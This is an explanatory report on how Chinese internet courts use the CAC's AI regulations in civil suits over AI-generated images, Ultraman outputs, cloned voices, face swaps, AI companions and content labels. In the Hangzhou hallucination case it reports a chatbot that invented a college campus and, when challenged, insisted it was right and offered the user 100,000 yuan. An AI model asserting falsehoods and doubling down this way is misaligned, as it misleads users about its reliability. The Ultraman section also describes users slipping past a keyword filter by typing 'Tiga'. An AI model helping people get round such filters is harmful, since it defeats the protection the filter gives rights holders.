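# How the Beijing Internet Court's AI rulings fit into China's AI regulation

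## China's AI rules and how a civil court can use them

The Beijing Internet Court is a trial court that hears disputes arising online and conducts its proceedings mostly online. Since 2023 it has decided some of China's first lawsuits over AI-generated images, cloned voices, face swaps and content labels. China has a series of narrow AI regulations, each covering one technology or practice, but no single AI statute for such cases. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services, issued these regulations together with other ministries. They set duties for companies and penalties that officials can impose.

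Private plaintiffs sue under statutes rather than the CAC's regulations. Someone whose face appears in a stranger's video relies on the Civil Code, the general statute on private rights and obligations, and an illustrator who objects to a copied picture relies on the Copyright Law. The judge in either case cannot impose fines on the CAC's behalf and, under China's citation rules, cannot cite the CAC's regulations as the legal basis of the judgment. But those regulations describe what a careful AI company does in far more detail than any statute, so a judge deciding whether a company was careless has good reason to consult them.

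### The court

The Beijing Internet Court opened on 9 September 2018, replacing the city's railway transport court. It ranks with Beijing's district courts, the lowest tier. In a white paper on its first year, the court reported 34,263 new cases, 26,607 of them copyright disputes. The eleven types of case it was originally assigned included copyright disputes and online infringements of personal rights, so its jurisdiction covered disputes over both AI images and AI copies of people.

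The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, changed the list of cases that internet courts hear from 1 November 2025. According to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction* (2025), which translates the new provisions, the internet courts lost online copyright disputes and "traditional" online infringements of reputation and general personality rights. They gained disputes over data, personal information and privacy, virtual property and unfair competition. The Beijing Internet Court's *2025年度部门决算*, its published accounts for 2025, now list nine case types. A new dispute over who owns an AI-generated picture therefore starts in another Beijing court, unless the city's high court assigns that type of case back with the Supreme People's Court's approval. A face-swap claim can still start in the internet court if the claimant pleads it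 as misuse of personal information.

Originally, intellectual property appeals from the Beijing Internet Court went to the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, and all other appeals went to an intermediate court (China Law & Practice, *In the News*, 2018). The 2025 provisions keep that division.

### Four sets of rules

The oldest of the four, the Algorithm Provisions, is available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Its definition of recommendation technology includes "generative or synthetic" algorithms, so it covers some AI generators as well as news feeds and shopping apps. The Chinese central government next issued the Deep Synthesis Provisions, in full the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). To the regulators, "deep synthesis" means using deep learning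 and similar techniques to make or alter text, images, sound and video. After ChatGPT's release, the government issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), and then the Labelling Measures, in full the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

| Rules | Issuers | In force | Whom they bind | Duties that matter in lawsuits |
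|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Provisions | CAC; industry and public security ministries; market regulator | 1 March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to supply information to users | Disclose how the algorithm basically works (Art. 16); offer an off switch, and explain uses that greatly affect a user's rights (Art. 17); take complaints (Art. 22); file the algorithm with the CAC (Art. 24) |
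| Deep Synthesis Provisions | CAC; industry and public security ministries | 10 January 2023 | Service providers, their technical supporters and, for some duties, users | Take complaints (Art. 12); prompt users to get consent before editing a person's face or voice (Art. 14); embed marks (Art. 16); add visible labels where content might mislead (Art. 17) |
| Interim Measures | CAC and six other bodies, among them the education and science ministries | 15 August 2023 | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China; some duties also cover use | Respect others' likeness, reputation, privacy and intellectual property (Arts 4, 7); label output (Art. 12); stop illegal content on discovery (Art. 14); take complaints (Art. 15) |
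| Labelling Measures | CAC; industry and public security ministries; broadcasting regulator | 1 September 2025 | Services under the three earlier sets of rules, content platforms, app stores and users | Visible labels (Art. 4); labels in file metadata (Art. 5); platform checks (Art. 6); declaration by users who post AI content (Art. 10) |

Providers must file an algorithm only if the service has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilisation. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must register its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and some other details. The authority checks whether the papers are complete, so a filing number is weak evidence that the system is safe. The number can still help a litigant in a modest way, because the provider must display it and link to the published information, which can show who runs the algorithm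 and what it is for.

Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, a company offering a face-swap or voice-cloning tool must prompt its users to notify, and get separate consent from, the person whose face or voice they are editing. This duty is narrower than a claimant might hope, because the company need not collect the consent itself. A dispute over it is therefore likely to depend on what the tool showed its users.

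The Interim Measures define a "provider" as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through a programmable interface (which lets one company's software call another's model). The definition doesn't depend on who trained the model, so a small website that rents a model from a larger firm can be a provider, and so can the larger firm. The Guangzhou Internet Court dealt with this situation in its Ultraman ruling. The Measures don't cover companies and laboratories that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

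Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes providers responsible "as the producers of online information content". The phrase comes from the regulation of online content, and the article does not mention compensation, so it does not by itself make a provider liable for every output as if its own staff had written it. The Civil Code still governs whether a chatbot provider should compensate a person harmed by the chatbot's output.

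The Labelling Measures require a platform to tell viewers how certain it is that content is AI-generated. If a file's metadata carries an AI mark, the platform must say that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user declares AI content, the platform must say that the content may be AI-generated. If the platform finds only visible labels or other traces of AI, it must flag the content as suspected AI-generated content. A defendant may want to invoke the exception in Article 9, which allows a provider to supply a file without a visible label at the user's request if its service agreement has spelled out the user's labelling obligations. The provider must then keep the logs for at least six months.

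### What a civil judgment may cite

In Chinese law, statutes passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank above the regulations of the State Council, the central government's cabinet. Those regulations rank above departmental rules, which are binding regulations issued by ministries and agencies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The China Laws Portal, an online database, classes the CAC's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) as a departmental rule. The Algorithm Provisions, which four agency heads issued as a numbered order, have the same form.

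The Labelling Measures may rank a step lower, as a "normative document", the general name for official documents below the level of rules. Departmental rules normally come with a numbered order, but the four agencies issued the Measures without one, under a notice asking recipients to follow them conscientiously (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, 2025, another translation of the same text).

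The Supreme People's Court's 2009 provisions on citing legal documents in judgments, titled *Bestimmungen des Obersten Volksgerichts zum Zitieren von normierenden Rechtsschriftstücken* in German translation, determine what a judge may do with each rank. Under Article 4, a civil judgment must cite statutes, official interpretations of statutes or the Supreme People's Court's judicial interpretations, and it may directly cite State Council regulations and certain local legislation. Article 4 does not list departmental rules. Article 6 lets a court use other normative documents to support its reasoning if the case calls for it and the court has found them lawful and valid.

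The 2009 provisions separate the legal basis of a judgment from the reasons for it. A civil court can order a company to pay under an article of the Civil Code but not under a CAC rule, though it can use the rule to explain why the article applies. In a suit against a government agency, Article 5 lets the judgment cite departmental rules directly. The Beijing Internet Court hears both kinds of case. If a company challenged a CAC penalty over a video there, the judges could cite the Deep Synthesis Provisions as law, but in a private suit over the same video they could use them only as support.

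The 2009 provisions give no test for how closely a civil judge must examine a rule before relying on it. Their German translator, Knut Benjamin Pißler, also points out that Article 6 uses a different term for "normative documents" from the other articles and that the reason is unclear. In *民事裁判援引规章及行政规范性文件的审查义务*, Wang (汪) argues that this examination differs from judicial review of government action, because the civil judge is only finding out which norms fit consistently into the legal order. For a departmental rule, Wang thinks the judge should check only the content of the relevant article. For a lower document, the judge should also check the issuer's authority and the procedure it followed. On that view, a court can still rely on the Labelling Measures, but because they are a lower document, it has more to check first.

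### From a regulatory duty to fault

Article 1165 of the Civil Code is the article that most often connects China's AI rules to civil law. Under its first paragraph, a person who through fault infringes another's civil rights or interests and causes harm is liable for that harm. A claim requires a protected right or interest, an infringement, harm, a causal link and fault. Fault can be intentional, but in suits against AI companies it is more often negligence, meaning that the company breached its duty of care by not taking reasonable precautions.

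The Code does not list reasonable precautions for a voice-cloning app. If the CAC's rules required a precaution and the company did not take it, the claimant can offer the omission as evidence of fault. The court must still ask whether the precaution was meant to prevent this sort of harm and whether taking it would have made a difference.

Suppose a shop owner uses a face-swap app to put a dancer's face into an advertisement, which the app also hosts. The operator never showed its users the required consent prompt, had no complaint channel and had not filed its algorithm with the government. The dancer writes to the only address she can find, and the advertisement stays up for three more weeks. Her claim against the shop owner is simple, since Article 1019 of the Civil Code forbids faking a person's likeness by technical means. Her claim against the operator requires fault. She can point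 to the missing prompt, because the rule requiring it is meant to protect people in her position, though the operator can reply that the shop owner would have clicked past it. The missing complaint channel probably helps her more, since it explains the three-week delay, and the judge can award damages for that period. The missing filing helps her little, because registering the algorithm would not have stopped the shop owner. If she wins, the court orders payment under the Civil Code and cites the Deep Synthesis Provisions only in its reasoning.

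Treating a breach of the rules as evidence of fault, which the company can rebut, seems better than either counting every breach as fault or ignoring the rules. It also fits the limits of the 2009 provisions. Ministries, not the legislature, write the rules, so if every breach counted as fault, the CAC would in effect set the terms of private liability. Many of the duties are also too broad to guide a judge (the Interim Measures require "effective measures" at several points), and others protect political or social order more than any individual. But without the rules, a court would have to invent a standard of care for each new product after the harm had happened, which is hardly fairer to the defendant.

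The fault test can also favour the company, because false output alone does not put a provider at fault. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim over a chatbot's false output. The court found that the provider had taken reasonable care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users that answers might be wrong.

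A claimant must prove the defendant's fault unless a statute provides for presumed fault or liability without fault. The Supreme People's Court's AI guidance of September 2026 confirms this, according to People's Daily's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》平衡保护个人信息权益与人工智能产业发展* (2026). The exception most likely to matter is personal information. Zhu (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, argues that when a chatbot produces false details about someone, courts should presume fault if the defendant is a personal information handler and otherwise require the claimant to prove it. A handler presumed to be at fault has to show that it was careful, and its record of compliance with the CAC's rules becomes part of its defence.

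### What the rules leave to the courts

None of the four sets of rules settles who owns what an AI system produces. The Interim Measures require providers to respect intellectual property rights, but the Copyright Law has to define those rights. The requirement therefore does not establish that a generated picture is a protected work, or that the person who typed the prompt is its author.

The rules also don't specify who compensates whom. A regulator enforcing the Algorithm Provisions can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend updates and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, none of which goes to the injured person. Where an algorithm greatly affects a user's rights, Article 17 makes the provider liable "according to the law", so the basis for liability has to be found in the statutes. The Deep Synthesis Provisions distinguish service providers, technical supporters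 and users, but contain no formula for dividing a loss among them.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, brings AI development and safety supervision into a national statute, and measures issued in 2026 cover human-like AI services such as companion chatbots. China still has no comprehensive AI law, as the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) noted when it presented the court's guidance in September. The current five-year plan proposes only to explore rules on who owns AI output and what developers, operators and users are each responsible for.

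## Two early rulings compared: the Beijing AI image case and the Guangzhou Ultraman case

Two of China's internet courts ruled on AI-generated pictures within eleven weeks of each other. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a person who had made a picture with an AI image generator owned the copyright in it, and its judgment cites no AI regulation. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI website to pay for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, and explained its decision by going through the Interim Measures article by article. The contrast comes mostly from the questions before the courts, rather than from Beijing ignoring the regulators and Guangzhou following them. The Beijing court had to decide whether a user owned an output, and the Guangzhou court whether a provider was at fault.

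### Li v. Liu: who owns a generated picture

On 24 February 2023 Li used Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, to make a photorealistic portrait of a woman at dusk. Two days later Li posted it on the social platform Xiaohongshu with a hashtag marking it as an AI illustration. On 2 March Liu, a blogger with about 46,000 followers, used the picture to illustrate a poem on another platform. Xiaohongshu adds a watermark with its name and the user's number to downloaded pictures, but Liu's copy had no such watermark. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

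The Beijing Internet Court's judgment in *Li v. Liu* (2023) describes how Li made the picture. Li downloaded a ready-made package of the software and two models that other people had shared online. Li then typed prompts for the subject, light and style ("golden hour", "film grain") and a much longer list of things to exclude, nearly all of it copied from a forum. Li also set the technical parameters, including the random seed, a number that fixes the noise from which the generator starts. After seeing the first result, Li changed the weight of one model, then the seed by one, and then added words about mood and pose. Liu used the fourth picture.

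Article 3 of the Copyright Law protects "intellectual achievements" in literature, art and science that are original and have some form of expression. The picture was clearly art and had a form of expression, so the dispute was over the other two requirements. For "intellectual achievement", the court asked whether a natural person had put intellectual effort into the picture. It found that effort in Li's design of the figure, choice and ordering of prompts, setting of parameters and selection of the final image. For "originality", it asked whether Li had made the picture independently and whether the picture showed personal expression. This test excludes "mechanical" results, which are the same whoever follows the formula. The picture met the test because the prompts and parameters reflected Li's choices about content and layout, and the successive adjustments reflected Li's taste and judgment.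 Li also showed in court that different prompts or parameters produced different pictures.

The court read too much into that demonstration. Changing the seed also alters the picture in ways no user can predict, so the variation shows that the output depends on the inputs, but not that the user controlled the result. The court accepted that the model had "drawn" most of the lines and colours. Its point about repeated adjustment and selection is stronger, since a photographer who takes many frames and keeps one also gets credit for the choice. The court said that each case needs its own assessment, so the ruling doesn't give copyright to everyone who types a prompt. Proof of the creative process became an issue in later cases.

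The judges then had to decide who the author was. Article 11 of the Copyright Law limits authorship to people and organisations, which ruled out the model. The model's designers had built a tool but took no part in making this picture, and their licence claimed no rights in the output, so Li was the only remaining candidate. The court also considered commissioned paintings, where the painter is normally the author however detailed the instructions. It reasoned that a painter has a will and adds their own judgment, whereas current models have no free will and are not legal subjects, so a person who uses one is using a tool.

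The judges' reasoning about free will rules out the model as a rival to Li, but a court could accept it and still conclude that nobody had created the picture in the legal sense. The Beijing court relied partly on policy to find that the picture had an author, reasoning that copyright exists to encourage creation and that protecting such pictures encourages people to create with new tools. In a later summary of the case, which China IP Law Update (2025) reproduces, the court said more broadly that ownership may depend on the original contributions of developers, users, owners or other participants. The user will therefore not necessarily win every case.

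The court found that Liu had infringed Li's right to make the work available online and, by removing the watermark, Li's right to be named as author. Li's losses and Liu's gains were hard to calculate, so the court used the statutory range of 500 to 5 million yuan. Liu had pointed to sellers offering 12,000 AI pictures for 9.9 yuan. The court didn't accept that such pictures were comparable to Li's, but it still awarded the minimum of 500 yuan, together with a public apology. Neither side appealed.

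The court based its orders on Articles 10, 53 and 54 of the Copyright Law. It had little reason to use the CAC's rules. The Interim Measures took effect more than five months after Li made the picture and Liu copied it. The Deep Synthesis Provisions were already in force, but their labelling duties apply to service providers, and no provider was a party to the case.

The court said that Li owned the copyright but should clearly indicate the AI technology or model used, and that the "AI illustration" tag was enough. It based this duty on the principle of good faith and the public's right to know, without mentioning a labelling rule, and did not make disclosure a condition of copyright. Users who post AI content now have to declare it under the Labelling Measures, which took effect almost two years after the court reached a similar position from general principles.

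### Ultraman: when an AI website is at fault

The claimant in Guangzhou, Shanghai Character License Administrative (SCLA), holds the exclusive Chinese licence to Ultraman from the Japanese owner, Tsuburaya Productions. In late December 2023, SCLA found that a website offering a chatbot and an image generator drew Ultraman on request. The site's operator had no image model of its own and sent users' prompts to another company's model through a programmable interface. SCLA sued, and the court ruled about a month later, on 8 February 2024. The published record of the Guangzhou Internet Court's *SCLA v AI Company* (2024) describes the judgment as possibly the first anywhere to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable for copyright infringement.

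The court first applied the Copyright Law. According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, the court presumed that the operator had had access to the Ultraman works because they are famous and stream on major Chinese platforms. It found that some generated pictures were substantially similar to the originals, which infringed the right of reproduction. Others kept part of the original expression and added new features, which infringed the right of adaptation. SCLA had also claimed infringement of the right to disseminate the works online, but the court saw no need to assess the same conduct again.

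Up to this point, the court had not needed to apply the AI rules or find carelessness. It turned to the rules because the operator denied responsibility for another company's model, and because SCLA sought damages, for which fault mattered.

The operator argued that the Interim Measures did not apply to a company that merely connects to someone else's model. The court rejected this, because Article 22's definition of a provider covers such companies. It then found three failures of care:

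- The site still had no complaint channel under Article 15 by the date of the trial, so a copyright owner had no easy way to report a picture.
- The site did not warn users, in its terms or elsewhere, against infringing intellectual property. The court read this duty into Article 4, because users may not realise that a generated picture can infringe.
- The site did not label its pictures, contrary to Article 12 and to Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

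The court awarded SCLA 10,000 yuan, including its reasonable expenses, of the 300,000 it had asked for. In setting the amount, the court considered Ultraman's fame, SCLA's costs and the operator's attempts to stop the pictures, according to Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?*. It also considered that only paying members could generate the pictures. The court said it would be unwise to overburden providers while the industry was young.

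The order to stop was more demanding than the damages. After receiving the court papers, the operator had blocked the word "Ultraman", but users could still get the character by typing "Tiga", the name of one version of him. The court therefore ordered the operator to use keyword filters and similar measures until ordinary Ultraman-related prompts no longer produced substantially similar pictures. A company that only rents a model can filter prompts and perhaps check outputs, but it can't remove a character from the model. The court accepted that limit and refused to order the deletion of Ultraman images from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) points out that SCLA had not sued the company that supplied the model, so the court never ruled on that company's liability.

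### Who made the picture?

The two judgments reach compatible results, but their views of who makes an AI picture are harder to reconcile. According to the Beijing court, the user creates the picture with a tool, and the tool's designer takes no part. The Guangzhou court found that the website operator reproduced and adapted Ultraman, although someone else typed the prompt and a third company's model drew the figure. One way to reconcile them is that the Beijing court was discussing authorship, and a business can be liable for supplying copies without being their author. Still, if the user creates the picture, it seems more natural to treat the user as the infringer and the website as, at most, a helper.

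Jiang and Wu (2024), in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, criticise the Guangzhou court for not considering whether the generated pictures were themselves copyrightable. The criticism seems misplaced for reproduction, since a copy infringes whether or not it is original. It is stronger for adaptation, which in Chinese law means altering a work to create a new original one. Under the Beijing court's test, that originality would have to come from a person's choices, and a user who asks for "Ultraman with long hair" has made far fewer choices than Li did.

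### Did the missing label cause anything?

An operator in this position could object that the missing "AI-generated" label should not count towards damages, because the site would have copied Ultraman just as much with the label on every picture.

Part of the reply is that the court found infringement because the pictures were similar, and considered the missing label only in deciding whether the operator had been careful. The court also said that labels protect copyright owners as well as the public. Without a label, people may mistake a generated picture for an official Ultraman image, and that confusion is a separate harm from the copying. This reasonably explains why the labeling rule is relevant. However, it would justify compensation for the confusion rather than for the copying as a whole, and the published accounts of the judgment don't report any evidence that viewers were confused.

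The other two failures are more closely connected to the copying. A complaint channel might have led the operator to block the character before SCLA went to court, and a warning might have deterred some users, but both links are guesses. Jiang and Wu say that by concentrating on the duty of care, the court shifted the burden of proving causation to the defendant, which spared SCLA the evidential difficulties that claimants face in Europe and America. This shift helps claimants a good deal, but it also makes the choice of duties important, because a defendant will struggle to prove that a missing precaution would have made no difference.

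Chinese scholars disagree about whether a court should use the rules in this way. Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, argues that the Interim Measures are public law, made under statutes on cybersecurity and data security, and cannot be a direct basis for copyright liability. Xiong adds that they are also a poor guide, since Article 22 treats the company as a provider of services while Article 9 gives it the responsibilities of a content producer. The difference matters in copyright law because a company that supplies infringing content infringes directly, while a service provider can rely on the "safe harbour", under which it generally avoids liability for its users' infringements if it did not know of them and acts once notified. Xiong would extend the safe harbour to generative AI by analogy. A provider would have to adjust its model once a particular prompt was reliably producing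 infringing pictures, but it would not have to prevent all such pictures in advance.

In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025), Xu Wei is more willing to use the rules to measure fault. Xu says a provider's fault in practice mostly consists of breaching protective norms, such as the Interim Measures' duties to use lawfully sourced data and set clear rules for annotating it. But a breach is normally negligent rather than intentional, because the provider can foresee infringement in general and not the particular picture. Xu therefore argues that damages should be modest, and even suggests that 10,000 yuan may have been slightly punitive if the site had generated only a few Ultraman pictures.

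The Guangzhou court found infringement under the Copyright Law, not because the site broke the Interim Measures, so Xiong's objection is not decisive. The court used the Measures to determine what reasonable care required, which China's citation rules allow. The weakness in its reasoning is that, according to King & Wood Mallesons, it inferred fault from each breach of the Measures with little inquiry into what the missing precaution would have achieved.

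### The duty of care in Hangzhou

Twelve days after winning in Guangzhou, SCLA filed a similar suit in Hangzhou against a platform on which users could train and share LoRA models. A LoRA is a small add-on that teaches an existing image model a particular character or style. Users had uploaded Ultraman pictures and trained a LoRA on them, which others could then use to generate the character. The law firm CMS dates the Hangzhou Internet Court's judgment to 25 September 2024 and the appeal court's decision upholding it to 30 December 2024.

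The Hangzhou court treated the users as the ones who chose the training pictures and decided what to publish. The platform had no general duty to review their material in advance. It could be liable only for contributing to their infringement, and only if it was at fault. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* lists the factors the court considered in assessing fault. The platform earned membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models. Ultraman was famous, and infringing pictures appeared on the platform's own home page. The LoRA reliably produced the character, so the platform could foresee the result, whereas the results of ordinary prompts are unpredictable. The platform also blocked the material quickly once SCLA sued, which showed it could have acted earlier. The court ordered it to stop and pay 30,000 yuan.

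These considerations concern what the platform could foresee, what it earned and what it could prevent, so they are tied to the copying much more closely than a missing label is. None of them is a breach of a CAC rule. The ruling also avoids the difficulty of deciding who made the picture, since the user creates it and the platform is responsible for its own part in it. CMS also reports that the courts favoured a lenient standard for data input and training and a stricter one for output and its later use.

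The same court used the Interim Measures again in a case about a chatbot's false output, often called the hallucination case. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about a college and got details of a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the chatbot generated replies insisting that it was right, offering him 100,000 yuan if it proved wrong and suggesting that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

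Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, dates his defeat to January 2026, when much of the press coverage appeared. CTILS's December date is correct, because the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had already taken effect.

The chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and the company had not used it to make offers. For the false information, the court first had to choose between fault and strict liability. It held that product liability, which does not require fault, did not apply, relying on the description of generative AI as a "service" in the Interim Measures. It also noted that a provider can't foresee or control every answer and that strict liability might hold back the industry.

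Fault was especially important because the user claimed purely financial losses, namely a missed chance to apply and the cost of checking the facts. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) explains that a court can't infer wrongdoing from that kind of loss, as it might from harm to property or to a person's likeness, so it has to find that the defendant breached a duty of care. SCLA didn't have this problem in Guangzhou because it could prove infringement of its copyright first and argue about care afterwards.

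The court based the duty of care on what the provider can control. It required strict review for content that the law prohibits. For ordinary inaccuracies, it relied on Article 4 of the Interim Measures, which requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The court read this as a duty to make reasonable efforts, not to guarantee correct answers. Providers must also warn users prominently that the output may be wrong, and give more pointed warnings when someone's safety or property is at risk. Services in fields such as healthcare or emotional companionship must meet higher technical standards.

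The company met these requirements. Its interface carried a notice that the content was for reference only and should be checked carefully, according to a second Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026) report. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before answering. It had also completed the required security filings and assessments, which the court counted in its favour, although such filings have little bearing on whether a chatbot gives correct information about a college's campuses. The user would probably have lost even if the company had not met the requirements, because he produced no evidence that he had missed an application and the court found that the false answer had not influenced his decision.

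Courts have since also applied the duty of care to an AI tool's purpose. EHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case puts spotlight on fake online reviews* (2026) describes an unfair competition suit over a service that wrote recommendation posts for a social media platform. The court found that two companies had failed to take reasonable care in how they ran the tool and in what it was for, and ordered them to pay 100,000 yuan.

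## Beijing rulings on cloned voices, face swaps, AI companions and labels

The Beijing Internet Court has rarely needed the Interim Measures, which the Guangzhou and Hangzhou courts used to work out what a careful AI company does. In its best-known cases on AI companions, cloned voices, face swaps and labels, it relied on personality rights, personal information rights and contract, and its published summaries name none of the CAC's rules. On these grounds it has held app developers, a data seller, a merchant and ordinary users liable. It has also stopped a platform from punishing a user over a missing AI label.

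The first four cases in the table come from the court's September 2025 collection of AI cases, and the fifth comes from a summary it published on 31 March 2026. The summaries name the rights at stake but do not give article numbers. They also rarely give the date of the defendant's conduct, so readers sometimes cannot tell whether a rule already applied.

| Case | Legal basis | Nearest duty in the CAC's rules | In force at the time? |
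|---|---|---|---|
| He: AI companions modelled on a celebrity | Rights in name and likeness; general personality rights | Respect others' likeness (Interim Measures, Art. 4) | No; the case number dates from 2020 |
| Yin: cloned voice of a voice actor | Rights in one's voice | Consent for personal information in training data (Interim Measures, Art. 7) | Yes by the April 2024 judgment; unclear when the company cloned the voice |
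| Liao: videos turned into face-swap templates | Personal information rights | Consent prompt for face editing (Deep Synthesis Provisions, Art. 14) | Unclear |
| Tang: post hidden as unlabelled AI content | Service contract | Platform checks (Labelling Measures, Art. 6); explanation of algorithms (Algorithm Provisions, Art. 17) | Art. 6 no; Art. 17 almost certainly |
| March 2026 case: false claims about a livestreamer's agency | Right to reputation | Declaration by users (Labelling Measures, Art. 10) | Unclear, probably not |

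### An app built on a celebrity

The oldest case concerned a bookkeeping app for phones. Users could create an "AI companion" by choosing a name, a profile picture and a relationship such as boyfriend, sibling or mother. Many chose a celebrity named He and uploaded the celebrity's photographs. The company's algorithm sorted these companions by relationship and recommended them to other users. Users could also "train" a companion by uploading text, portraits and animated expressions, which the software filtered and sorted with the help of some users. The app then sent pictures of the celebrity and flirtatious lines to suit the topic of the chat.

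The court found that the company had infringed He's rights to name and likeness. It also found a breach of general personality rights, which protect dignity and personal freedom, because users could form what felt like a real relationship with He, who had never agreed to it.

Although users had uploaded the photographs, the court treated the company as a content provider rather than a neutral technology provider, so it could not rely on the safe harbour for hosts. This was because the company's rules and algorithms organised users and encouraged them to produce the infringing material, which the app's main function depended on. The court ordered the company to apologise publicly and pay compensation for financial and emotional harm. The company appealed but then withdrew its appeal.

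Article 9 of the Interim Measures later put all providers in a similar position, whereas the court examined what this company had built. The court's method seems better for deciding civil liability because it allows different results for different services. In another case, a studio's former employee sold unauthorised models of two virtual performers on a website for digital models. The court held the employee liable but not the website, after considering the type of service, how far the site intervened in the content and whether it profited directly.

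### Owning a recording without owning the voice

Yin, a voice actor, found works on several popular apps that used Yin's voice but that Yin had never recorded. Yin had once made recordings for a cultural media company, which owned the copyright in them. The media company passed audio to a software company, which used a single recording to build a text-to-speech product and sold it on another firm's cloud platform. A technology company bought the product through a reseller and offered the voice to its own users through a programmable interface. Yin sued all five companies.

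The Civil Code applies its rules on likeness to voices, so the court had to decide whether the general public, or people in the relevant field, could recognise Yin in the synthetic voice from its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. The product used only Yin's voice, and when the judges compared the synthetic voice with Yin's in court, they found the two highly consistent.

The media company and the software company said they had authorisation. The court held that copyright in a recording does not include the right to let others clone the speaker's voice. The media company could license the recording, but only Yin could consent to the cloning. A company that buys recordings to train a voice model therefore needs permission from both the copyright owner and the speaker.

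The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay damages. It found no fault by the cloud platform, the reseller or the technology company, so they paid nothing. The technology company still had to apologise in writing along with the software company, so a claimant can get an apology from a company that was not at fault.

The consent prompt in the Deep Synthesis Provisions would have done little to protect Yin, because the software company had cloned the voice before any user entered text. Article 7 of the Interim Measures fits the case better because it requires consent or another lawful basis for personal information in training data. But it applies only from August 2023, and the company may have cloned the voice before then.

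A bookseller fared worse than the companies that had bought Yin's voice. In 2024, an expert on education and parenting named Li (not the Li of the image case) found videos advertising the bookseller's parenting books. A livestreamer had made the videos from Li's lectures and an AI copy of Li's voice. The court held the bookseller jointly liable with the livestreamer because the bookseller had commissioned the promotion, profited from it and had the power to review the videos, and should have asked whether Li had agreed. The rulings probably differ because a buyer can more easily foresee a problem with permission when an advertisement uses a well-known person's face and voice than when a software catalogue offers an anonymous narrator.

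### A face swap that removed the face

Liao, who posts short videos in historical Chinese costume, sued the operator of a face-swap app. The operator had used Liao's videos without permission to make templates into which paying users could insert a face. Each template showed someone else's face but kept Liao's make-up, hairstyle, clothes, movements, lighting and camera cuts.

The likeness claim failed because viewers of the templates would recognise someone other than Liao. The court accepted that a likeness can extend beyond the face to a distinctive body part or gesture, but held that costume, make-up and lighting are separable from the person. The operator also had not mocked or distorted Liao's image.

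Liao won the claim over personal information. To make a template, the operator had to collect videos containing Liao's face, and an algorithm then had to blend some of Liao's features and expressions with those in a new photograph. The court treated this as processing Liao's personal information without consent. The operator said that a third party supplied the face-swapping technology, but the court still held the operator liable and ordered a written apology and compensation for emotional harm.

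Liao's face was personal information even though nobody could see it in the finished video, because personal information rights depend on what the company feeds into the system, while likeness depends on what the audience sees. One objection to the ruling is that the remedy does not match the loss. Liao's main complaint was presumably that someone else was selling the work that had gone into the videos, and the court left that claim to whoever owns the rights in them.

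An actress won a likeness claim in the same court in March 2026. *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026) reports that a short drama used a face swap to put her face on a character, and that viewers believed she had taken part. The court ordered two companies to apologise on their video platforms and compensate her.

### Tang and the unexplained detector

Tang posted an answer of just over 200 Chinese characters on an online platform, advising readers to learn to drive during a quiet holiday because people with jobs rarely find the time. The platform required users to label AI content. It classified the answer as unlabelled AI content, hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied using AI, lost an appeal to the platform and sued for breach of contract.

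The court has not published the date of its judgment, but it almost certainly ruled before the Labelling Measures took effect. The court's collection of 10 September 2025 already described the judgment as final, after the platform had appealed and withdrawn the appeal. The Measures had then been in force for only nine days, too short a time for a lawsuit and an appeal. The court publicised the case again in November 2026, so some recent reports make the ruling look new.

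The judges agreed with the platform that it could check whether posts were AI-generated and act on what it found, because its notice about labels was part of its contract with users. They also held that users must label AI content truthfully as a matter of good faith, the principle the court had used in *Li v. Liu*.

The court said that a user in Tang's position should normally produce some initial evidence of human authorship, such as drafts or source files. But people write short answers straight into a text box, so they have no drafts to show. Because the platform both ran the detection tool and judged the result, the court required it to prove or explain its finding.

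The platform offered as evidence the filing it had made for its algorithm, but the court could not confirm that the filing was related to the dispute. Such a filing cannot show whether a chatbot wrote a particular answer. The platform also said that human reviewers had checked the answer. The reviewers counted writing as human only if it showed very obvious human emotion, though many people give driving advice without emotion. The court found that this standard had no scientific basis and little persuasive force.

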